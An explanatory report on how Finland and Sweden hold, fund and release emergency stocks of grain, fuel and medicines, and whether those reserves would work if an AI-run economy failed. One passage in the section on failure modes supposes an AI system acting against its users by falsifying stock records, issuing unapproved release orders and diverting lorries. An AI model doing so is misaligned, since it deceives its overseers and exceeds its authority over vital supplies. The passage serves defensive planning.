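# National emergency reserves and whether they could outlast a failed AI-run economy

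## What an emergency reserve is, and when it is independent of normal supply

An emergency reserve is a stock of goods that a state keeps, or requires or pays others to keep, so that people can live through a breakdown of normal supply. It usually contains fuel, grain and medicines. Finland has a state agency that manages such reserves. Sweden no longer has the large state stores of earlier decades, but it is starting to rebuild its food reserves under an act that took effect on 1 July 2026. Planners in both countries have mostly prepared for war, blockade and interrupted trade. A newer question is whether such reserves could sustain a society whose production, logistics and administration ran on AI systems that had stopped working. Much of the answer has little to do with AI, because many modern reserves are part of the commercial system they back up and could fail along with it.

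### Stocks, flows and months of cover

Storing goods is only one way to provide security of supply, the broad term for this field. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency (2026), which coordinates this work, defines the term in *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* as the ability to secure the goods, materials, services and critical infrastructure that a society needs during serious disruptions and emergencies, and to prepare for these in advance. The Finnish act, printed in parliament's reply to the government bill (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 177/2025 vp*, 2025), gives production, services and infrastructure the same status as goods.

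Swedish texts more often use the term civil preparedness for the non-military part of readiness, which is the ability of authorities, firms and households to keep essential functions going. Regeringen's *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (2026), the Swedish government's draft food-reserve bill and the reasons for it, divides civil preparedness into civil defence and peacetime crisis preparedness. Civil defence and military defence together make up total defence, a single plan for war and the threat of war. The older version of total defence had an economic branch, which Ericson (2026) says was shaped by the threat that Sweden's trade and links with other countries would break off, partly or completely. Emergency stocks were one response to that threat.

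A reserve is a stock that shrinks when people use it, while normal supply is a flow, measured in tonnes or litres a month, from harvests, refineries and ships. The usual way to compare the two is months of cover, which is the stock divided by normal monthly consumption. A country that uses 30,000 tonnes of wheat a month and stores 270,000 tonnes has nine months of cover. Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports nine months for Finland's grain and five for its oil products.

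The measure is useful, but it is easy to read too much into it. It assumes that people keep consuming at the normal rate, which they may not. It also leaves out the processing and transport needed to get food from the stock to people. Nine months of grain is nine months of bread only if mills and bakeries are running. And because the measure is a national average, a full silo in the south counts towards the cover of a town in the north even if no lorry can make the trip.

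### Three ways of holding goods

A *state emergency stock* consists of goods that the state owns and releases only by government decision. An *obligation stock* consists of goods that the law requires companies or hospitals to hold above their normal inventory. A *turnover stock* is a reserve that a company keeps fresh by selling old goods and replacing them, while always holding the agreed quantity.

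Finland uses a similar division. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Methods and tools* lists three kinds: national emergency stockpiles, compulsory stockpiles that companies and other key operators must hold, and security stockpiles based on agreements between companies and the agency. The act on security stockpiles, as amended in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki turvavarastolain muuttamisesta* (2026), permits them both to protect the population's livelihood and safety and to keep production going. So a reserve may hold raw materials for factories as well as food and fuel.

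The three terms overlap. "State emergency stock" refers to ownership and release, while "turnover stock" describes how the goods are kept fresh, so the same tonne of wheat can be both. The Finnish agency is responsible for the national stockpiles but says it "does not have actual stockpiles of its own", because it agrees quantities with companies that turn the goods over in their normal operations.

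Sweden's new act, *Lag om beredskapslager av varor i livsmedelskedjan* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), explicitly allows a private company to hold state-owned goods under contract, and the state's right to them carries over to any goods of the same kind that replace them. The Swedish government (Regeringen) prefers company storage on cost because firms already have warehouses and distribution channels and can sell goods before they spoil. Its proposal for a national supply strategy, *Upprätthålla, kompensera, prioritera*, likewise gives priority to larger turnover stocks at suppliers or users and keeps wholly state-run stores for certain cases. The Swedish Board of Agriculture (Jordbruksverket) had already reached much the same view on grain in *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning i kris och krig*, but added that the state should own the grain so that it can decide freely how to use it when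 a crisis develops quickly.

### Spare suppliers, self-sufficiency and ordinary inventory

A spare supplier replaces one flow of goods with another. If a refinery closes and a foreign one sells the missing diesel, no reserve has been used, and the arrangement can last as long as the second refinery is willing to sell and ships can sail. A reserve stock runs out, but its goods are already in the country. According to SOU's *En modell för svensk försörjningsberedskap* (2023), the report of a Swedish government inquiry, a society needs emergency stocks and prepared changes of production for disturbances that cause shortages trade with the outside world cannot cover.

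Self-sufficiency is the capacity to produce at home what the country consumes, so it too is a flow. A country can grow all of its own wheat and still import the fertiliser, the seed treatment and the bearings for its combine harvesters. This is why the Swedish government (Regeringen) wants the Swedish act to cover seed, fertiliser, crop protection, feed, machines and spare parts as well as food. A store of inputs keeps domestic production going through a transition, and would probably feed people for longer than tinned meat bought with the same money.

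Stocks might also weaken the incentive to find other ways of handling a shortage, as the Swedish National Board of Trade argued during the consultation on the bill. The government disagreed, saying that stocks are only a small part of its work on food. But it conceded the more important point that storing goods does not create endurance unless the rest of the food chain is also robust.

A reserve differs from ordinary business inventory because somebody has a duty to keep the goods even when selling them would be most profitable, and a rule fixes who may end that duty. The goods themselves may be the same grain in the same bin. A firm holds inventory for its own trade, in whatever quantity is profitable, and may let it fall to nothing. In a shortage, high prices give it good reason to sell. The Swedish act allows release of a reserve in war or danger of war, or when an exceptional event has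 caused a food shortage or a considerable risk of one. Regeringen concludes from these conditions that nobody may use the stocks to regulate the market.

All this storage provides time. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency states in *Security of supply in Finland* that the grain and oil buffers are meant to buy time while public bodies and firms activate their own contingency plans. This assumes that something else will take over before the reserve runs out.

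### Six questions about independence

A decoupled reserve is one that people can still reach, use and distribute when the normal supply system has failed. Probably no large reserve is decoupled from everything. A fuel depot inside the country can supply fuel during a blockade but may be useless in a power cut if its pumps are electric. So the label means little unless the failure is specified. Six questions help identify most of the dependencies.

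**Who owns the goods, and who may release them?** In Sweden the state owns the new food reserves, and the government decides when to use them and whether and how to share them out. In Finland the full cabinet decides on releases in declared emergencies and a ministry decides at other times, with a separate rule for medical goods. The Swedish government chose state ownership so that the state could get at the goods in a crisis without further steps. It rejected the Royal Swedish Academy of Agriculture and Forestry's proposal that companies own the stocks and receive public support for storing them. State ownership also protects the reserve if the company holding it goes bankrupt. But if a release needs a government decision, the government must be able to meet and get its order to the warehouse.

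The Finnish act (Eduskunta) requires the agency to keep state stocks usable and physically accessible. Oil must be stored where it can reach end users within a set time. In the Swedish consultation, the Defence Research Agency pointed out that storage depends on transport, and the agricultural academy wanted each store to match the production around it so that less has to be transported.

**What power and machinery do reserves need?** Grain usually leaves a large silo by conveyor, fuel leaves a tank by pump, and some medicines spoil without refrigeration. The Swedish Energy Agency asked for a plan covering backup power, vehicle fuel and transport for the volumes in store. It wanted the plan to allow for long power cuts and for the growing number of lorries that will need charging. The Swedish government replied that it may have to consider such things when it decides what to store. The act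 as passed has no rule on backup power, so if the responsible agency wants to require it, it will have to do so in its contracts.

**Which data and software are needed to find and move the stocks?** This dependency is the easiest to overlook. In a shared silo, the state's wheat looks the same as the company's. Under the act in Svensk författningssamling, an entry in the accounts or a contract for a stated quantity within a defined store can make a purchase valid against the company's creditors. In both cases, only the record distinguishes the reserve from the rest of the stock. If the only record is in a warehouse system that has stopped, the people at the gate may not know how much grain they can load or for whom. A monthly printout would fix that at almost no cost. Secrecy makes the problem slightly worse, since the Finnish agency classifies the details of its stocks, as National Emergency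 Supply Agency's *Finances* notes, and fewer people can then reconstruct a lost list from memory.

Finland's emergency stocks circulate through trade, which prevents losses of quality and quantity. Swedish contracts typically require the holder to build up the stock, sell goods before they spoil and buy new ones. Both systems depend on customers who want the old goods and suppliers who can deliver replacements.

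After emergency stocks are released in Sweden, the government decides whether to restore them. Refilling them then depends on the next harvest, a seller and a means of payment. If the failure outlasts the stocks and nothing has replaced normal production, the reserve can be used only once.

### A sealed silo and a working mill

Two hypothetical stores, each holding 12,000 tonnes of state-owned wheat, show how the answers conflict. One is a sealed silo in the countryside with a caretaker and a diesel-driven auger, a screw that lifts the grain out. The other is a turnover stock at a commercial mill that grinds 3,000 tonnes a month.

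| Question | Sealed state silo | Turnover stock at the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and release | State; opens on a government order | State; the mill hands over the wheat on a government order |
| Location | 80 km from the nearest mill | At the mill, on the edge of a town |
| Power and machinery | Own diesel engine; lorries | Grid electricity, electric conveyors; lorries |
| Data and software | Paper ledger; one owner, one product | Stock and dispatch software; the state's share is an entry in it |
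| Freshness | State swaps the wheat every few years at its own cost | Mill grinds old wheat and buys new wheat every week |
| Replacement after use | State must buy and haul a new load | Ordinary deliveries refill it, if farmers still deliver |

If the mill always grinds the oldest wheat first, no grain in the stock is more than about four months old (12,000 ÷ 3,000). The same arithmetic limits the size of any turnover stock. A company that sells *q* units a month, and must sell each unit within *L* months, can keep at most *q* × *L* units fresh. Wheat keeps well, so its limit is high. For a product that lasts 18 months and whose buyers insist on 12 months of remaining life, the limit is six months of ordinary sales. Rotation cannot work for a product with hardly any ordinary trade, such as an antidote that hospitals almost never use, so somebody has to pay to throw old stock away.

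Rotation through normal trade keeps the mill's wheat usable at low cost, but it also ties the reserve to that trade. If trade stopped tomorrow, rotation would stop too, but the wheat would be at most four months old and would stay good for a long time. The immediate problems would come from keeping the reserve inside a working business: the conveyors would have no power, the stock software would not respond, and the dispatcher's screen would be blank. A turnover stock at a mill with a generator, a printed stock list and two employees who know how to run the line by hand would be far more independent than the table suggests, and it would rotate just as well.

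The silo has the opposite weakness. It opens without the grid or software, but it holds whole wheat. People can boil that, but bread needs a mill, and the nearest one is 80 km away with the same dead conveyors. The reserve is therefore independent only up to the first step that needs a machine running on the grid or software. The silo also goes untested. When a conveyor jams at the mill, somebody notices within the hour because customers are waiting, but a seized auger or a damp patch in the sealed silo can go unnoticed for years, until the grain is released.

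### Shared dependence in numbers

The mill's stock is almost always in good order, but it is likely to fail if the economy does. The silo is less reliable on an average day but less likely to fail along with everything else.

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that engineers study these failures because a shared cause can cancel the benefit of having a backup. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), who study software in nuclear control systems, divide the idea into a shared cause of failure and a coupling mechanism that carries it to more than one component in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. For a food reserve, the cause might be the loss of a logistics platform, and the coupling would be the warehouse's reliance on that platform to book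 its lorries.

Let the economy fail with probability 1% in a given year, and let the reserve be unusable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons such as damp grain or a broken pump. If the two are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. That is 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. Now suppose that half of the economy's failures also disable the reserve. In that half the reserve is certainly gone, and in the other half it is still unusable 5% of the time:

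0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.00525

The result is 0.525% a year, or about once in 190 years, more than ten times as often. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real country, and are meant to show how the result changes when they do. In general, the yearly probability of losing both is *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *u*), where *p* is the yearly probability that the economy fails, *u* is the share of time in which the reserve is unusable for its own reasons, and *c* is the share of economic failures that also disable the reserve.

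| *c*: failures that also disable the reserve | *u*: reserve unusable for unrelated reasons | Both fail, per year (*p* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.145% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.525% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.505% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50% |

The last three rows compare better maintenance with fewer shared failures. When half of the failures are shared, a perfect maintenance programme only lowers the figure from 0.525% to 0.50%. Cutting the shared part from half to a tenth lowers it to 0.145%. A storage agency would naturally spend money on inspections, quality tests and fresher grain, but these do little against a failure of the whole economy until someone reduces the coupling.

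The same formula applies to the two invented stores. If the mill has *u* = 1% and *c* = 50%, it fails together with the economy in 0.505% of years. The silo does so in only 0.24% of years, even with a much higher *u* of 20%, because its *c* is 5%. It would have to be out of order almost half the time to do as badly as the mill. This comparison covers only the rare collapse, though. In a bad harvest or a three-week port strike, the mill stock is much more useful because the wheat is already where it will be ground.

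Evidence on how often backups fail together comes mainly from industries that keep careful logs. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of such failures at nuclear power plants in nine countries. It has 394 entries for diesel generators, each a case where a single cause made two or more generators fail or work less well. In 36 of these cases, every generator in the group failed at once. Digital control equipment has only 10 entries, of which 5 were complete failures. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, and the project intends to draw only qualitative lessons from them for now. Still, half is much higher than the 9% for diesel generators, and digital control equipment is more like the software that runs a supply chain.

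Two other findings apply to reserves better than the counts do. First, human actions in design and operation were the main causes of complete failures, ahead of manufacturing defects. Second, the database has begun to collect events that cross from one type of component to another. The nine so far tend to involve electrical power, diesel generators or shared piping. An economy and its grain reserve are also very different, but losing something both depend on, such as electricity, could make both fail.

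### What it would mean for an AI-run economy to fail

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions in production, logistics and administration, and few people can take over. A port where software plans the unloading does not qualify if the staff could plan it on paper tomorrow. No national economy fits this definition in 2026, so both the AI-run economy and its failure are hypothetical.

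Failure here means that AI systems stop producing usable decisions in so many sectors at once that food, fuel and medicines no longer arrive normally. Legislators did not write reserve laws with this event in mind. The Swedish government (Regeringen) gives the aftermath of war, a war elsewhere that disrupts trade, a natural disaster and a global shortage as examples of an exceptional event. The wording of the Swedish act still looks broad enough to include a failure of AI systems, and the act lets the government respond to a considerable risk of shortage before one occurs.

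Three cases need separate treatment, because a reserve that is adequate in one may be worthless in another.

In an outage of days or weeks, the systems stop and then come back. Only food and fuel need replacing in the meantime, and almost any reserve is large enough for that, so the number of months it covers hardly matters. The reserve is useful only if people can open the stores and move the goods within days. The mill's stock is already in the right place, but the staff must be able to run the machinery by hand. The first load from the distant silo may not reach a mill before the outage is over.

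A permanent loss can leave the tractors, mills, lorries and workers intact but remove the decisions that coordinated them, along with the skills that people lost while AI systems made those decisions. The reserve then has to last until people relearn how to run production or build a simpler system to run it. A war scenario from the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) has a similar course: stocks give firms time to change their production, and if the crisis drags on, society moves to new permanent structures and favours options that it can repair and manage within the country. But that scenario has a public administration that steers production, consumption and labour, whereas in a failed AI-run economy the administration has failed too.

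*A system that acts against its users* might falsify stock records, issue release orders that nobody approved, or send the lorries somewhere else. The formula above is of little help here, because a capable opponent would choose failures that also disable the reserve, so nobody could estimate *c* from past failures. The questions about data and machinery change from whether the store works without the system to whether the system can get at the store. A hand-operated lock and a paper ledger gain a value that they do not have in the other two cases. So does secrecy, but only if the system does not already have the information. The Swedish act forbids people who help to run a store from passing on what they learn about it, but that does not help when the software managing the warehouse already has the stock list.

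## How Finland holds, pays for and releases its reserves

Finland began building large stores of grain and fuel in the 1950s and kept them after the Cold War, so we can apply the six questions about independence to a real system with a long record. Finland deliberately keeps most of its reserves within ordinary trade, and the harder answers result from that choice.

### From wartime committees to a permanent agency

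The Finnish Government's *Government Report on Security of Supply*, drafted in 2022, traces Finland's security of supply planning to the supply crisis of the First World War. Committees for the wartime economy followed in the 1920s. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* treats these committees as ancestors only "in spirit" and traces the agency's actual roots to the National Board of Economic Defence of the 1950s.

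*Suomen huoltovarmuus 1950-luvulta nykypäivään* (2025), an account from the Finnish Reserve Officers' Federation (RUL), traces the concept of security of supply mostly to the experience of industrial managers, who did not want a crisis to catch the country's production and livelihood by surprise. A programme of planned industrialisation, partly for economic defence, started in the same decade, as did the large grain and fuel stores.

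Legislation followed in the 1960s, and the energy crisis of the 1970s showed how strongly events abroad could affect Finland. The government first set general objectives for security of supply in 1988. Parliament passed a new act in 1992, and the National Emergency Supply Agency opened at the start of 1993.

That was an odd time to open such an agency. The Soviet Union had just dissolved, Finland was in a deep depression, and other countries, including Sweden, would soon sell their reserves. Janne Känkänen, the agency's head, said in a speech for its thirtieth anniversary that Finland had stayed focused in good times too, but this is praise from an insider and explains little.

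Geography explains more about Finland's reserves than the Cold War does. The Finnish government lists the country's special features as a cold climate, a remote location, long distances, energy-intensive industry and dependence on imports and sea transport. None of these changed when the Cold War ended. Because Finland depends on sea transport, a closure of the Baltic would hurt it regardless of who was responsible.

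How Finland paid for the stocks probably mattered too. From 1993 the agency ran a fund outside the state budget, financed by a small charge on energy, so the stocks did not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money in every budget round. Companies sold and replaced the goods in the course of trade, which limited waste. Neither arrangement prevented a sale, though. Under the current Act, a government that closes or shrinks the state stocks must move the matching part of the fund's capital into the state budget. If the same rule applied in the 1990s, Finland kept its stocks even though finance ministers had something to gain from selling them.

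### The agency and its network of companies

The Act that the Finnish parliament passed in December 2025 has been in force since 1 April 2026. It makes each ministry responsible for security of supply in its own field, while the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates their work and supervises the agency. The agency plans the state stocks, buys and sells the goods, and checks on the companies that hold them. It also looks after the obligation stocks and the agreement-based security stocks.

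Until 2026 the National Emergency Supply Agency was a public body with its own board of directors, which decided far-reaching matters. It is now an ordinary government agency under a director general, and its staff have become public servants. The agency says the change was made because its "significant public powers" fit a government agency better. A steering group with members from every ministry has replaced the board. It monitors funding, strategic decisions and performance targets, according to the agency's *New Security of Supply Act enters into force* (2026).

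The National Emergency Supply Council works alongside the agency. It analyses threats, gives opinions and assesses whether the company network covers the right industries, but it has no power to release reserves. The chair and at least half of the other members must come from companies. The current chair is the chief executive of the telecoms company Elisa. The council had 26 members, according to the agency's annual review (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, *Vuosikatsaus 2024*).

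*Pools* do most of the practical work. A pool is a standing group of companies, organisations and authorities from one industry, such as shipping, aviation or liquid fuels, that works under a contract with the agency. Several pools make up a *sector*, such as energy or food. About 1,500 companies and dozens of authorities take part, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Scenario on the use of military force against Finland* (2026). Pools run exercises, tell the agency about problems in their industry and help their members plan for disruptions.

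Companies take part voluntarily unless a law specific to their industry requires it. But when the agency asks for information it needs to monitor the supply situation or secure critical goods, companies must provide it free of charge, without undue delay, and in writing if requested. The agency can threaten a fine to enforce this.

A 2025 review of the network showed that the National Emergency Supply Agency needed to look more closely at how industries depend on one another. In response, the agency added a Digital Society sector, with four new pools for digital services alongside the existing Media Pool. The agency also concedes that participants' roles could be clearer.

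If software failed widely, this network might be as useful as some of the stocks, because people who have trained together know whom to call about a tanker or a mill. But they would need a way to reach each other, and their companies would still have to employ people who can do the work. If an industry had handed its operating decisions to AI systems, the managers in its pool would have nobody to send.

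### A fund fed by a small charge on energy

The National Emergency Supply Fund pays for the stocks. Its regular income is the strategic stockpile fee, which the state collects along with excise duty on energy. The National Emergency Supply Agency lists the old rates, which came to about 0.5% of the retail price.

| Energy product | Old stockpile fee |
|---|---|
| Electricity | €0.00013 per kWh |
| Petrol | €0.0068 per litre |
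| Diesel and light fuel oil | €0.0035 per litre |
| Heavy fuel oil | €0.0028 per kg |
| Coal for heating | €1.18 per tonne |
| Natural gas for heating | €0.084 per tonne |

The unit in the gas rate is probably a misprint for megawatt-hours, which would put the fee on a tonne of gas close to the fee on a tonne of coal. Either way, few people would have noticed the charge. A household paid 65 cents a year if it used 5,000 kWh of electricity, and a driver paid 34 cents to fill a 50-litre tank with petrol.

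By 2022 the fund's income had been falling for years. The Finnish Government said this was because nobody had adjusted the rates for inflation since 1992 and because people were moving away from fossil fuels. The table illustrates the second reason. A petrol car driven 15,000 km a year at 7 litres per 100 km brought the fund €7.14 a year. An electric car driven the same distance at 18 kWh per 100 km brought in 35 cents, about a twentieth as much.

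Under the new system the fee is higher and comes mainly from electricity. The agency's announcement of the reform gives no rates, but for electricity to provide most of the fee revenue, its rate must be several times the old €0.00013 per kWh, and perhaps more than ten times. At the old rate, even 100 terawatt-hours, which is more than Finland uses in a year, would have raised only €13 million. The agency's total revenue in 2022 was €222.8 million, some of it presumably from selling old stock.

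In the same year the fund's balance sheet stood at €2.3 billion. This included shares, notably in the grid company Fingrid, which the new Act moved to the agency's own balance sheet on 1 April 2026. The fund's capital now consists of the goods in store, other property and uninvested money. The Act caps the fund's liquid assets at €150 million, and anything above that goes to the state budget. With the government's permission, the fund can also borrow up to €600 million, three times the limit the agency reported before the reform, and the state backs the loans. In a crisis, the agency could therefore raise at most about €750 million on top of its regular income, or roughly €130 per person in Finland.

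All of this money depends on the economy that the reserves back up. A fee on electricity can't be collected when the power or the billing stops. Borrowing requires a bank that can transfer money, and buying supplies requires a seller who has them. The fund is much less useful in a crisis that closes foreign markets than in one that leaves them open.

In 2021, Parliament's Audit Committee found that the fund had become a general source of money for preparedness projects across the administration, while ministries' own preparedness had weakened. The fund was paying the salaries of permanent staff at the National Cyber Security Centre. Multi-year commitments made outside the budget also reduced Parliament's control of spending. The National Audit Office was less critical and considered a separate fund justified where exceptional circumstances require quick, flexible funding.

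The reform addresses part of this criticism. The agency's running costs now come from the state budget, where Parliament votes on them, and the fund may not support work that the law assigns to another authority. Parliament soon returned to the subject, and Eduskunta's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi huoltovarmuuden turvaamisesta ja Huoltovarmuuskeskuksesta* (2026) contains an amendment to the paragraph on what the fund may pay for.

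### Targets that guide but do not bind

The Act contains no quantities. The government sets those in a separate decision and issued the current one in October 2024 (Valtioneuvosto, 2024). In it, the government states that the decision is not legally binding in the way legislation is. The decision guides ministries, regional authorities, municipalities and the agency, and some of its aims may need extra money that the budget has yet to provide. An outsider who wants to hold the state to a number of months can therefore cite a published policy but not a legal duty.

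The decision also changed how the fuel stock requirement is calculated. The previous decision, from 2018, required stocks to cover five months of *normal* consumption. The current one starts from at least five months of *crisis-time* need, which planners must estimate from the needs of power and heat generation, traffic, the armed forces and the internal security authorities.

The new rule could raise or lower the target. Suppose the country normally uses 100 units of fuel a month, so the old rule required a stock of 500. The new rule would require 300 if rationing cut crisis use to 60 units a month, but 600 if military traffic and oil-fired heating raised it to 120. The new measure is more realistic, because war changes consumption, but it depends on an estimate that outsiders cannot easily check.

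The decision requires society to be able to withstand disruptions of its digital environment using substitute ways of working, backup systems and backup connections. Planners must also consider how AI, robotics and quantum technology affect continuity. But the decision also states that it is impossible to prepare for every risk, and that security of supply measures cannot manage some serious disruptions.

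### Who acts at each stage

The agency plans its work with a framework called SUUNTA, Finnish for "direction". The framework sorts disruptions by duration and by severity, and the severity determines who acts.

| Severity | Who leads | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Daily business disruption | The company concerned | Its own continuity plans, with guidelines, training and exercises from the agency |
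| Security of supply disruption | Companies and authorities together, without state control | Shared information systems, shared equipment, contracts made in advance |
| National emergency supply disruption | The state | Emergency stocks, reserved production, repair capacity, crisis funding, emergency powers |

A company can usually cope alone when only its own business is in trouble. Cooperation begins when a disruption lasts a long time or hits several companies at once, so that none can recover alone or quickly enough. At this level, people's livelihoods are not yet in danger, and companies still handle most of the disruption through the market.

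Under the framework, the state steps in and releases its stocks when a disruption threatens society as a whole and neither the market nor individual authorities can resolve it alone or fast enough. The framework sets no date for a release, so a sudden and general failure could lead to one in the first week, while a long shortage of one component might never do so.

The durations reflect how people and markets adapt. The *crisis phase* covers the first three weeks to three months, when surprise and lack of control are greatest. *Serious disruption* runs from there to about six months, and *escalation* from six to twelve. During this period people begin to adapt and their methods become clearer. *Protracted disruption* begins after twelve months, as new routines form and companies find new ways to make money by meeting people's needs. The last stage is *adaptation*, or a return to something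 like normality. The National Emergency Supply Agency calls all these times indicative.

Even under state control in the most serious disruptions, the agency expects to need the special capabilities and networks of individual firms. The framework also relies on markets recovering, with business solutions supposed to ease the situation in the second year. That is reasonable for a war or a blockade, where managers and technicians still know their trades. If the failure of an AI-run economy removed the ability to coordinate production, and few people could take over, the first level of the framework would be missing and the second would have little to coordinate. The state would then have to act from the first day, but would still need companies to move the stocks.

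### The legal route to release

The cabinet decides whether to open most state stocks in declared emergencies, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment decides at all other times. In its proposal to Eduskunta, the government described this as clarifying how the state sets up and opens stocks. The Act does not list grounds for opening a grain or fuel store, so ministers can respond to events that legislators did not foresee, including a failure of AI systems.

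The Finnish Government describes all the state stocks as a last resort. As a rule, it uses them only in major disruptions or emergencies affecting the whole country. Companies and public bodies use their own supplies first.

Medical goods have a stricter release rule. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health can release them only on one of three grounds. The first is that patients or disease prevention require the goods and the commercial, obligation and security stocks in the country are insufficient. The second is that the conditions in the communicable diseases act apply. The third is that Finland is sending aid abroad or cooperating with other states and does not need the goods at home. The ministry can also decide who receives the goods, what they may use them for, how much they get and what they pay.

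A third route applies to security stocks, the extra raw materials that companies own under agreements with the agency. A company needs a permit before it can use them in its own production, and the Eduskunta text gives four grounds:

- a widespread supply problem outside the company's control, or a likely threat of one, would stop or greatly reduce its production, and using the stock matters for security of supply;
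- Finland's international energy agreements require a release;
- a temporary shortage would stop or greatly reduce production, and using the stock would not seriously endanger security of supply;
- the goods are about to become unfit for use.

The ministry grants permits in the first two cases and the agency in the last two. Each permit must state the material, the quantity and the date by which the company has to refill the store. A company that breaks the rules must repay its storage subsidy with interest. In 2022 the government admitted that many regarded this system as heavily regulated and bureaucratic. It then named only the ministry as able to grant permits. Letting the agency decide the smaller cases should save some time.

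The Act also allows the agency to make *production reservations*, in which a company agrees in advance to make goods in a crisis. The agency may call on them only in a serious disruption or an emergency. A production reservation costs less than a full warehouse and leaves no stock to go stale, but it is the least independent form of reserve because it requires a working factory.

The agency carries out a decision to release reserves, and its director general can ask the police for help if a holder refuses access or a store needs protection. This requires little technology, since a minister can sign the decision on paper and a courier can take it to the warehouse. The Act does not name a substitute if neither the cabinet nor the ministry can act, although other emergency legislation may fill that gap. Ministers also need to know what is missing and where. They rely on the agency's picture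 of the supply situation, which the pools help assemble from company reports, so if the companies' own systems are down, this information will be harder to get than a signed decision.

### How far the system is independent

Finland's answer is strongest on ownership and release, and the other five questions are harder. The state owns its emergency stocks, two ministries and the cabinet share the decisions, and the agency's inspectors may enter a holder's premises.

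As for where reserves are kept, the Act sets a delivery deadline only for oil. Other goods fall under the general duty to keep stocks usable and physically accessible. That duty presumably covers power and machinery too, since a tank is not usable if nobody can pump from it. But the Act does not specify which failures a holder must plan for. A warehouse manager could reasonably plan for a burst pipe or a day without electricity and never consider a month without the dispatch system.

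Finland relies on trade both to keep track of its reserves and to keep them fresh. "All stockpiles are integrated into natural logistics chains", the National Emergency Supply Agency writes, and all the goods are commercially saleable. Finland has chosen the mill over the sealed silo in the earlier comparison, and has accepted that its reserves depend on the same stock software and haulage as ordinary trade. This design suits the agency's stated purpose of buying time well, as long as the logistics chains keep working.

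The choice of goods ties the reserve even more closely to industry. The state does not store products that keep badly or quickly become obsolete, which rules out ready-made food and technical components that need frequent replacement. Many of the stored goods are raw materials. Grain needs a mill, metal alloys need a factory, and most fuel needs an engine or a boiler. The stores can therefore help keep production running but can do little to replace it. They also could not supply new computers if the old ones failed, because the state avoids storing such components.

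Replacing used reserves would depend on the fund and on open markets. The agency appears to release goods normally by selling them, since gains and losses on released goods go into the fund's accounts, so a payment failure could hold up their release. Finnish banks and other financial companies have moved important systems and data abroad, and the Finnish Government warned in 2022 that losing access to them could stop payments, card purchases and securities trading in Finland. The government also judged that preparedness in the financial markets fell short of its own targets. A new act that year improved preparedness, but only for daily payments. The agency could presumably hand over goods on credit against a signed receipt if someone had decided this beforehand and told the warehouses.

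### What outsiders can check

Finland has good reason to keep the details of its stocks secret, since a map of fuel depots would help saboteurs as well as researchers. The public can see the targets, the general kinds of goods and the total value of the balance sheet. The National Audit Office examines the fund's accounts and administration every year. Such an audit can establish that the grain in the books exists and is fairly valued, but it is not designed to test whether staff could load that grain by hand.

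Secrecy therefore hides the information that matters most for common-cause failure. If one company runs ten grain stores in ten towns with one dispatch program, all ten could stop on the same morning. Nobody outside the system can estimate how often a failure of the economy would also disable the reserve without knowing who holds the goods and what equipment they use. The agency could safely publish some of this, such as the share of stores that staff managed to open and unload without network connections in an exercise, because that figure would not reveal any store's location.

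There is little independent criticism of the system. The Finnish Government drew on three reviews from 2020 and 2021: one by a consortium led by the University of Vaasa, one by the National Audit Office, and one by the council, which was reviewing a system it belongs to. Together with the organisation's own assessments, they identified weaknesses in the fund, the law, the stocks, the company network, information about the supply situation and Parliament's role. The government still concluded that the system works well, and it credited the law for the quick measures taken during the pandemic, even though that period included the trouble over face masks in 2020. The 2025 review of the network compared Finland with Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Germany, the United States and Japan, and found Finland's cooperation between state and companies exceptional in quality and scope. That finding comes through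 the agency, and it concerns how well people work together in meetings and exercises, not how long the stores would function if the companies' systems stopped.

In 2025 the National Emergency Supply Agency surveyed the digital security of 140 companies that are critical to security of supply. Their ability to deal with cyber threats was the same as in 2022, although cybercrime had grown, a result the agency calls regrettable. The reserves move through companies' ordinary logistics, so an attack that stops a company's warehouse system can also stop the state's goods there from moving.

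## How Sweden gave up its reserves and is rebuilding them

Sweden, like Finland, held large emergency stocks during the Cold War, but it emptied them in the 1990s. The first state-owned grain to replace them was in storage by June 2026, more than 25 years later. Sweden's case therefore offers evidence, which Finland's cannot, about why a country drops a reserve it has not needed and how long it takes to rebuild one.

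### Total defence and its civil half

The military half of total defence is a separate organisation with five regions. Civil defence is mostly a task that agencies, county boards, municipalities and companies take on in addition to their normal work. They must be able to keep operating under heightened alert, a legal state that the government can declare in war or danger of war.

For 2025–2030, the Swedish government wants civil defence to support the armed forces, keep society's most important functions running, protect civilians and sustain people's will to defend the country. Because of that last aim, the stockpiling act covers food that is decisive for the will to defend as well as essential food. The act doesn't list specific products, though coffee would be an obvious candidate.

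### Stocks for a three-year blockade

During the Second World War, trade disruption halved Sweden's imports of essential farm inputs and food. After the war, the country built an extensive food security system with stocks of both inputs and food. *Values and costs of emergency stocks of agricultural inputs* (Gren et al., 2026) outlines this history and reports that storage capacity for inputs grew greatly during the Cold War. The National Board of Economic Defence (Överstyrelsen för ekonomiskt försvar) was responsible for the stocks until 1986, when a new board for civil preparedness took over. The paper instead names the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, which opened only in 2009.

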